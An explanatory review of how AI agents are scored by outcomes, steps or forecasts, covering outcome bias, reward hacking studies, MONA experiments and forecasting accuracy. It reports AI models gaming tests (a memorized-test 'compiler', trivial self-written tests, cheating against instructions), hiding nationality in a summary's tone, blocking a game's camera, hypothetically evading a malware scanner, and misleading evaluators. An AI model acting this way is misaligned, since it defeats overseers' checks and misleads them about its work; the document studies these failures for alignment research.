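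The measured effect of AI tools on software production varies widely with the stage at which it is measured. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who started using AI tools with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%.

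The difference continues after release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. Most had more new apps, but total use of new apps in the first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. Three months is still early for an app that takes a year to attract its users.

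An evaluator who judged AI tools by commits would see six times the gain seen by one who judged them by releases. Demirer and colleagues think the main reason is that people still have to review and release the software, and they haven't become much faster at it. The gap therefore doesn't mean that most of the extra code was bad. A later measure is not always fairer, since scoring a coding agent by releases could penalize good code that is waiting for a busy reviewer.

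No published account seems to describe a company training a language model on results that took months to arrive. Cursor comes closest, because its feedback includes whether an edit stays in the codebase, but it waits hours rather than months. In live tests, its training increased the measure of edits that stayed by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Effects this small take a lot of data to detect. If 70% of edits had stayed before, the rule of thumb would require about 13,000 edits per group to detect the improvement, which is feasible for a popular coding tool but not for a company that completes a few hundred long projects a year.

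Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on complete results to be rarer but "crisper" than feedback on single edits, which could partly make up for the wait. If judging complete results halved the standard deviation of the scores, a developer would need only a quarter as many scores to detect an effect of the same size.

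## Does judging by results reward luck and gaming?

People who judge a decision after seeing its result give luck too much weight, even when they know exactly how good the decision was. Over many cases, most of the luck averages out. Comparing results in pairs creates a more persistent problem, because each comparison records which result was better but not by how much. Training on such comparisons can favor an action that usually does slightly better but occasionally does enormous damage. Gaming is a separate risk, greatest when the "result" is an automatic check that an agent can pass without doing the job.

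### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias means letting a result change your opinion of a decision when the result gives you no new information about the decision's quality. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides on a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. Students rated the thinking behind the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

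Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight thought they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

Students might have suspected that the physician knew something the description left out, so Baron and Hershey also tested simple gambles. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings. Students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing, but only 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

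Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the medical experiment with 692 people. Students in the original experiment had rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. The new study used a separate group for each version, and the groups' ratings differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations.

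### A game in which the judge sees everything

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested whether the bias persists when money is at stake and the judge can see an agent's effort perfectly. They recruited 266 students to play agents and principals (the people the agents work for). A principal wins $6 if a six-sided die lands on a winning number. The principal starts with one winning number, and the agent can buy the principal up to four more at $0.50 each. The principal sees how many the agent bought and can then pay to reduce the agent's earnings by up to $4. The die roll gives the principal no further information about the agent's effort.

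In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, principals who saw the roll before setting the penalty took $0.67 less from agents after a win than after a loss. Each extra number an agent bought reduced the penalty by $0.36, so a lucky roll helped an agent almost as much as buying two more numbers. When principals set the penalty before seeing the roll, each extra number reduced it by $0.57, which is 58% more, although the difference is uncertain (p = 0.08).

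Over many rounds, the bias weakens the agent's incentive to buy numbers by less than a fifth. Each extra number also raises the chance of a win by one in six, which saves the agent another $0.67/6, or about $0.11, on average. Buying a number therefore saves the agent about $0.47 when principals see the roll and $0.57 when they don't. But a number costs $0.50, so on these estimates buying one pays for itself only when the roll is hidden, and even this modest loss of incentive can change what an agent does.

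Badly aimed penalties also did harm. A $1 penalty led an agent who had bought fewer than four numbers to buy 0.12 more in the next round, but it led an agent who had bought all four to buy 0.19 fewer.

Brownback and Kuhn tried two remedies, and neither worked. First, they let principals choose whether to see the roll before deciding on a penalty. About 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost them $0.25. The penalties in this group depended on effort even less than before. Second, they had 99 outsiders with no stake in the roll decide the penalties. Relative to effort, luck affected the outsiders' penalties exactly as much as the principals'.

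The outsiders hadn't lost anything, so disappointment can't explain their bias. Brownback and Kuhn suspect that people treat luck as a sign of character. They showed another 100 people what an agent had bought in one round and asked them to guess the agent's average over all rounds. The guesses were 0.16 numbers higher after a lucky roll. Something similar may have led the lottery winners in Huber, Hill and Lenz's game to keep their allocators. Brownback and Kuhn also cite *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, which found that even professional basketball coaches adjust too much to results compared with other information about how their team played.

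The agents understood the bias better than the principals did. When agents could choose whether to reveal the roll, they revealed 85% of good rolls and 46% of bad ones. Revealing a win cut the penalty by about $0.44.

A developer can require reviewers to record their opinion of a patch's design before they see how it turned out, even though the principals wouldn't choose such a rule for themselves. The developer can also collect the results directly instead of letting the agent report them. Hiding the results permanently would be a mistake, though, because a reviewer can't tell the chance of an outage by reading a patch, whereas the principals could count the numbers an agent had bought. Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence when the judge knows less than the person who decided, or when many similar cases reveal the true odds. An outage in one shop is weak evidence against a patch,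 but full disks in 90 shops out of 100 are very strong evidence.

### Why comparisons hide rare disasters

Suppose a safe action always yields 1, while a risky one yields 2 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The risky action is much worse on average:

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-20) = -0.2$$

As with single simulated futures, an evaluator who sees one real result of each and correctly picks the better one will prefer the risky action 90% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

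$$r(\text{risky}) - r(\text{safe}) = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The evaluator has made no mistake and shows no bias. The calculation doesn't use the size of the loss, so the score would be the same if the disaster caused a loss of 20,000 instead of 20. More comparisons only make the score of 2.2 more precise. If the model starts out choosing both actions equally often and the penalty for departing from that starting behavior, $\beta$, is 0.5, training makes it choose the risky action about 99% of the time.

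Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when something missing from the data, such as luck, affects the evaluator's choices, the reward model ranks options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value, and no other method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone.

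Large benefits for a few people can disappear in the same way. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although the few students who need it lose far more than the others gain.

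Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that comparisons normally put the options in the right order if luck varies in the same way for every option. A shop's ordinary ups and downs in sales would therefore do little harm, since they affect all patches alike. Comparisons can mislead when an option carries a risk of a rare, large loss that the alternatives don't share.

One fix is to compare total results over many cases. The table shows what happens when the evaluator compares the combined results of several risky actions with those of the same number of safe ones.

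| Cases in each total | How often the risky action wins | Reward model's score, risky minus safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 35% | −0.6 |
| 20 | 12% | −2.0 |

With 20 cases, a single disaster outweighs all the small gains, so the risky action has better results only if there are no disasters. Seven cases are enough for the safe action to have better results more often than not. Larger groups are necessary when disasters are rarer. If one case in 1,000 goes wrong, and the loss is big enough to outweigh the rest, about 700 cases are needed.

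The other fix is to use the size of each result as the score. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that ordinary regression on numerical values recovers the average, which here is 1 for the safe action and −0.2 for the risky one. An online shop can do this easily because it can measure both faster pages and outages in dollars. But neither fix works until a disaster appears in the data. Ten risky actions have a 35% chance of producing no disasters, in which case any method based only on results will favor the risky action.

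Many of the things AI models do have no price. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked raters how much they would pay to get the chatbot answer they preferred instead of the alternative, and collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs. This took raters roughly 6 to 10% longer than just picking a winner. On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which answer won. Some of that advantage is to be expected because only the first model had seen any amounts, but the result does show that the amounts weren't just noise. They also report that training on the amounts improved chatbots' scores on standard tests. However, raters gave the amounts right after reading the answers, so the method measures how much an evaluator cares about a difference but doesn't correct for consequences that haven't happened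 yet.

Training on comparisons can also damage a model that predicts consequences, such as the simulators in hindsight feedback. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that could accurately predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a block past a fragile object. They trained it further on truthful comparisons of which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occurred in that situation, and the model then rejected many safe pushes. When they trained it on the outcomes themselves instead, at most 1.4 points moved onto such outcomes. A developer who has real results should therefore train the simulator on them directly.

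### Passing the tests without doing the job

Developers often call a score "outcome-based" when it depends on whether code passes its tests, but passing is only an early sign of success. The online shop's patch A passed its tests on the first day and filled the disk on day 90. Training on tests is therefore a kind of immediate scoring in which a program gives the score.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between passing tests and producing working software. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a text parser to an operating system kernel. Each task had visible tests, which checked features one at a time, and hidden tests, which used the same features together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables or group some rows, and a hidden test would do both in a single query. The instructions required everything that the hidden tests checked.

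The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap also grew with program size. At the 90th percentile of runs, it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Giving agents more rounds to improve their code didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

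Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. An agent that honestly tries and fails to make its features work together leaves the same gap as one that cheats. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits gaming. The distinction matters less for training, though, because the bad program gets almost full marks either way.

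Cheating is easier to identify in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which covers about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In each programming problem, one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to bypass tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test. A developer who trained on these tests would reward the agents that cheated and penalize every honest one.

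How much agents cheat depends on the task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) reports that no agent gamed a set of competition mathematics problems, while auditors found gaming in most runs on another task. When GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 gamed a task, they mostly looked up which test questions they had failed and wrote training examples to cover them. The GPT models gamed the tests much less often, usually by repeating the same procedure with different random starting points and keeping the best score.

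A developer can exploit luck by making many runs and picking the one with the highest score. Suppose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 identical runs will typically score almost two points above the average, although it is no better than the other 19. The developer can remove this advantage by rerunning the chosen version and counting only the new score.

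Tests can also reject solutions that work because, as OpenAI points out, programmers often write them to confirm one particular fix. An agent trained on such tests learns to guess what the original programmer did, which may not be the best design.

Keeping some tests hidden, as Zhao and colleagues did, helps a developer notice these problems. But hidden tests lose much of their value once their results go into the training score. Training will then reinforce whatever happens to pass, even if the agent never reads the tests.

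### Scoring the steps instead

Process-based review scores the steps and reasons behind an action, whatever its result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) is the first thorough comparison of this approach with judging by results for language models, using grade-school math problems. One model trained on those of its own solutions that ended in the right answer, while the other trained on complete solutions written by people.

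The two models got almost the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% for the outcome-trained model and 22.3% for the process-trained one. But when the final answer was right, the outcome-trained model had made a mistake along the way 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the process-trained model. In one case, the outcome-trained model correctly worked out that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". The human checkers often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the 19.8% could be anywhere from 8 to 32%. Later versions that used reward models showed the same pattern.

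Uesato and colleagues were surprised to find that a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right matched people's judgments of individual steps 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. Recognizing a sound step was probably easier for the reward model than working out the answer. When they used it to train the outcome-based model, the share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer.

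According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lightman and colleagues later showed in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) that feedback on each step can improve mathematical reasoning, and they released a large set of such feedback. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also describes step-by-step scoring as more effective in mathematics but harder to build.

Developers have nevertheless moved toward rewarding outcomes wherever a computer can check them. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, describes outcome rewards as one of the main methods for mathematics and code because they are reliable and need few resources. Step-by-step scores usually come from another trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can be biased and open to gaming, whereas a trustworthy check of the final answer is hard to fool. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026)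 reports that models trained only on outcomes can learn shortcuts, while those trained on steps can produce long, needless chains of reasoning.

Much of this disagreement depends on how easily a wrong method can reach a right result. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that right answers with faulty reasoning were very rare in mathematics, where there are so many possible answers that a bad method seldom reaches the right one. When models only had to pick the better of two responses, where random guessing would be right half the time, they often picked correctly but gave a flawed explanation. An AI judge trained only on whether it picks the same winner as a person could therefore learn to judge for bad reasons.

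### Choosing between results and steps

Uesato and colleagues recommend judging by outcomes when a reliable and complete measure exists, and by process otherwise. Chip design suits judging by outcomes because a computer can measure a layout's area and power use, while few people could say whether each placement was wise.

Process-based review suits work whose results an agent could influence in ways nobody wants. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize a user's total satisfaction, which might nudge the user toward tastes that are easier to satisfy. Training that scores each action separately does not reward that later change. However, the reviewer has to understand the work. Watching every step can also push the agent toward whatever looks conventional, as clients did to the fund manager in Prat's model.

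Rare disasters are another reason to look at the steps. If a patch has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing customers' payment details, the shop can't wait for hundreds of results, but an engineer might find the flaw in an afternoon. Page speed can be judged by results because the shop gets thousands of measurements every day.

For patch A, the shop should use both a design review and the measured result, in that order. A reviewer first scores the design without knowing how it turned out. The developer adds the result 90 days later, measured in dollars across all the shops that installed the patch. If a patch the reviewer rated highly fails in one shop, bad luck is a reasonable explanation, but if it fails in most of them, the reviewer missed something. A patch that the reviewer thought careless but that had excellent results deserves a second look before it goes into training, because the agent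 may have been lucky or gamed the measure.

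## Can evaluators foresee consequences well enough to score at once?

Foresight approval means scoring an action at once, by the evaluator's forecast of its consequences. A reviewer who works out on the first day that patch A will fill the shop's disk on day 90 doesn't have to wait for the outage or simulate it. In small experiments, training on step-by-step approval has kept models from learning to cheat over several steps, but such training can't correct a bad forecast. AI now predicts public events about as well as professional forecasters, but that is weak evidence about how well anyone can foresee the effects of an AI's work.

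### Why reward only the next step

An AI rewarded for distant results may reach them by means nobody has checked. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for making money online and discovers it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner for malicious code might catch the ransomware. But if the developer trains the agent against the scanner, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

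Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), tries to remove the benefit of such plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows it. If $r_i$ is the score at step $i$ and $\gamma$ is the discount, training favors the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots$$

MONA drops all the later terms and puts a forecast in their place:

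$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate result of the step, and $r_i^{A}$ is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the job.

Suppose the shop's agent first writes the tests for its patch and then writes the patch. The reviewer scores thorough tests at 0.8 and weak ones at 0.6, because the weak ones look a little odd. The patch then scores 0.7 on the thorough tests and 1.0 on the weak ones. With no discount, ordinary training favors weak tests, because their total is 1.6 and the total for thorough tests is 1.5. MONA favors thorough tests because it trains the first step only on that step's scores, 0.8 and 0.6. The reviewer needed only a slight preference for thorough tests and didn't have to realize that weak ones would raise the patch's score.

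David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, points out in an interview that RLHF on single chatbot answers already works much like this (Filan, 2025, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*). The difference matters for agents that take many steps. A developer might stop an agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

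MONA therefore defends against long schemes but doesn't improve a short-sighted evaluator's judgment. If the reviewer likes patch A because it is fast, MONA will train the agent to write patch A. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent flattery either, because a single flattering reply is enough to win approval.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on programming problems, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. As in the example above, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. An AI judge scored the tests for correctness, and the program's score depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The model already solved such problems too well to leave room for improvement, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer.

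After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA called Python's sorting function. Over ten training runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the models' own tests but higher on tests the researchers had withheld.

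Filan asks why MONA avoided the trivial tests, since they were correct too. Lindner answers that the AI judge probably also scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The result therefore probably depends partly on judgments the evaluator wasn't instructed to make, though the team never tried a judge that ignored thoroughness. Human reviewers make such judgments too, but if the reviewer in the example had scored both sets of tests at 0.7, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer the thorough ones.

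The second task was to decide on loans without using the applicant's nationality. The model summarized each application, was penalized if the summary mentioned nationality, and then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the "right" decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

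Ordinary training pushed the score well above 0.4, while the penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1. The model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the application. With MONA, the score reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and ordinary training still led the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, so the penalty can't have caused the hiding.

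The third task is a simple computer game on a grid. The agent scores a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera first can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that an agent under ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. An agent trained using MONA with perfect forecasts never cheated and played as intended in 99.9%.

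Real evaluators can't forecast perfectly, so Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with a model that learned from examples which moves lead to cheating and which lead to proper play. The best version also produced no cheating, but the agent played as intended only 11.9% of the time and usually failed to finish the job. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that seldom finishes anything has few chances to cheat, so we can't tell whether learned approval would stay safe with full training.

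Farquhar and colleagues had already added random errors to the perfect forecasts. The agent then played properly less often, but letting it optimize over a few more steps restored good play without leading it to cheat. Random errors are easier to tolerate than systematic ones. Heath also tested forecasts with a systematic error, but the runs were too short to show how much harm would come from a shared blind spot, such as overlooking a disk that fills slowly.

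These results are good evidence that crediting each step separately can remove an incentive to cheat. But the two language tasks had only two steps each, and Lindner calls the lack of realistic demonstrations the main gap in the work.

### What the method gives up

Suppose an expert scores each action by how well things would go if the expert took over right after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent perfectly trained on these scores does at least as well as the expert, because it always takes the action the expert rates highest, which may be better than the one the expert would have taken. Lindner finds this plausible for research, where recognizing a good proposal is far easier than thinking of one.

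But the agent won't learn a brilliant plan if the evaluator can't recognize that it's good. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Lee thought about the move for a long time instead of dismissing it, and commentators partly understood it once they saw it. People can make sense of some other surprising moves by looking about ten moves ahead. To estimate how much ability is lost, Filan proposes training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player.

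In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, which they thought needed only better monitoring. They expect MONA to become useful when AI can cheat in ways that monitors miss.

How much is lost depends on how the evaluator arrives at the score. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the evaluator scores a step | Main drawback |
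|---|---|
| Asks whether it would help the evaluator finish the job | Rejects good steps that only the agent could build on |
| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits the evaluator can't foresee |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the job in a simulator | The agent can nudge the evaluator into completing the cheat |
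| Lets the agent finish the job in a simulator | Rewards any cheat that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues tested something close to the fourth method on the loan task. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the result became the summary's score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, although it was optimizing only one step. They take this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the simulated kind that Liang and colleagues used for their shopping chatbots.

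The warning is fair, but the loan experiment was also flawed because its score for the final decision rewarded the use of nationality. Liang and colleagues scored purchases by whether they suited the customer, so an agent couldn't score well by causing a bad purchase. Simulated consequences are dangerous when the measure of a good result is faulty. Foresight approval protects against that fault only if the evaluator doesn't foresee the faulty measure and reward steps that raise it.

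### The dispute over myopic training

Training is myopic if it credits each action only with that action's own score. In 2020, AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes capable agents much harder to train and brings no clear gain in safety. Suppose an agent sends an email and nobody can tell yet whether that was wise. Under ordinary training, the evaluator can wait and score the reply, and the algorithm passes credit back to the email. Under myopic training, the evaluator has to judge the email immediately. Similarly, DeepMind could train AlphaGo by scoring wins and losses, but a myopic evaluator would have had to understand the value of every move.

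Ngo also doubted that the resulting agent would behave differently. To train a capable agent, the evaluator must score each action by where it leads, so the long-term goal is already in the scores. For any approval score $M(s,a)$, which rates action $a$ in situation $s$, there is an ordinary reward that makes the same behavior best:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the situation that follows. In the example of the shop's tests, with no discount, thorough tests would get a reward of $0.8 - 0.7 = 0.1$ and feeble ones would get $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$. Adding the patch's later score gives totals of 0.8 and 0.6, the reviewer's original scores. An agent under ordinary training would then write thorough tests too.

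Rohin Shah, later the senior author of MONA, replied that somebody has to forecast consequences anyway, because no one can wait a century for feedback on a single action. Shah would rather leave that to the evaluator than to an agent whose idea of a good result nobody has checked. Shah also thinks small mistakes in approval do less harm than small mistakes in a reward for results. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race, which a person judging each turn wouldn't have approved.

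The formula gives some support to both Ngo and Shah. Ngo is right that the agent's good behavior doesn't depend on a short horizon, since a long horizon gives the same behavior with suitable rewards. But those rewards come from the reviewer's approval, with the patch's later score subtracted so that it can't outweigh the reviewer's judgment of the tests. As Shah pointed out, a developer who has that approval could train on it directly, and the algorithm wouldn't need to work out which step deserved the credit.

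They also disagreed about manipulation. Ngo imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To score the first paragraph, the evaluator imagines the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined book is persuasive or looks certain to sell, the evaluator approves the first paragraph and so rewards the plan. When Filan raised this argument, Lindner agreed that the agent with the best possible score might behave this way, but thinks training is unlikely to find such a plan because its early steps would usually look worse to the evaluator than honest ones.

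Filan argues that partial foresight is the most dangerous kind, because an evaluator who foresees a scheme's payoff but not its method will reward it. For example, a reviewer might correctly predict that a new corporate structure will raise profits without realizing that it will do so through fraud. An evaluator who doesn't foresee the payoff has no reason to reward the scheme, and one who foresees both the payoff and the method will reject it. Improving an evaluator's forecasts could therefore make training less safe for a while, if predictions of results improve faster than understanding of methods.

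Ngo is right about the drawback, and the loan experiment with the fixed decision-maker supports the view that detailed forecasts of results can bring back the incentive to cheat. Shah is right about consequences that nobody can wait for. Shah's claim that mistakes in approval are mild is more convincing when the evaluator reacts to the step itself, as with the circling boat, than when the evaluator considers only the expected outcome.

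Many cases fall between scoring on an immediate forecast and waiting a century for the outcome. The shop can wait 90 days for patch A's result, then score each of the agent's steps separately, knowing that result. Ngo and Shah both discussed this compromise, which spares the reviewer most of the forecasting. But Ngo noted that an agent whose steps had misled the reviewer by day 90 would earn high scores for all of them.

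### How good are the forecasts?

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares professional forecasters with AI forecasting programs, or bots, on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). The bots have caught up quickly:

| Period | Bots' score against the professionals |
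|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. This suggests that a developer who wants AI judges to forecast would do better to choose a few with good records than to average many.

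The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of prediction. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute compares new AI models with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable. The objection applies less to Wilson's comparison, because the professionals competed in the same season as the bots.

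A tie shows only that the two teams are about equally good, not that either is good enough to train an AI. The forecasters' questions also differ from the ones a reviewer faces. In the spring round, for instance, forecasters predicted how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, which they could estimate from past deliveries and news reports. A reviewer judging a new patch has no news coverage and perhaps no similar patch to consult.

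Forecasting contests can also hide the errors that matter most in training. Suppose a patch gains the shop \$1,000 if it works and costs \$20,000 if it causes an outage, and the true risk of an outage is 10%. On average the patch loses \$1,100. A reviewer who puts the risk at 3% expects a gain of \$370 and approves it. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for an outage, 0 for none). On average, the reviewer's mistake worsens that score by only

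$$(0.10 - 0.03)^2 = 0.0049$$

whereas always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. So a forecaster could rank near the top of a contest and still approve patches that lose money. With these stakes, the reviewer should approve only if the risk is below 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, and has to be accurate near that line.

### Chains of short forecasts

A developer could improve long forecasts by training on their results, but then has to wait for the results. A proposal called recursive forecasting breaks the wait into short stages. To predict whether patch A will cause an outage within 90 days, a model gives a probability on the first day and a new one every ten days. The developer scores each forecast by how close it comes to the next one, and scores the last by what actually happens. If $p_t$ is the forecast at stage $t$ and $Y$ is the outcome, the scores are

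$$-(p_t - p_{t+1})^2 \quad \text{and, at the last stage,} \quad -(p_T - Y)^2$$

The best final forecast is the true probability of an outage given what is known by then. The best forecast before it is the average of the values the final forecast might take, which is the true probability given what is known at that point. The same reasoning applies to each earlier forecast, back to the first day. A shop with patches of every age could score all nine kinds of forecast within ten days.

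Small biases can add up along the chain. If every forecast understates the risk by two percentage points compared with the next, the first of nine is 18 points too low. Training should correct this, because each two-point gap lowers a score, but it needs accurate results at the end of the chain.

Recursive forecasting is mainly meant to get honest answers from a model that already forecasts well but has learned to say whatever will score well soon. It requires that the forecast have little influence on the outcome and that the model be unable to tamper with the final measurement. According to the proposal, training another AI to raise the forecasts is also risky, because that AI may learn to mislead the forecaster or corrupt the final measurement. Foresight approval uses forecasts this way, so recursive forecasting may be more useful for checking finished patches than for scoring the agent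 that writes them.

### When the agent can influence the forecast

An agent in training scores better if the reviewer underestimates the risk of its patch, whereas Tesla's delivery figures don't depend on fooling a forecaster. Trained models have already misled people who were judging them, including the shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still gain by convincing a rater that a step will turn out well.

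The MONA paper suggests that an agent could explain why its action is a good idea before the evaluator scores it. The explanation might help the evaluator understand a plan that looked pointless at first, which could recover some of the performance that MONA gives up. The paper also warns that this makes cheating within a single step more likely, because the agent can use its explanation to persuade the evaluator as well as inform it.

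A developer could measure which effect is larger. The shop has old patches whose results it knows, so it could ask some reviewers to forecast those results from the code alone and others from the code and the agent's explanation. If the explanations help reviewers tell sound patches from harmful ones, they are worth showing. If they make reviewers more confident in sound and harmful patches alike, the developer should remove them before anyone scores the patch.
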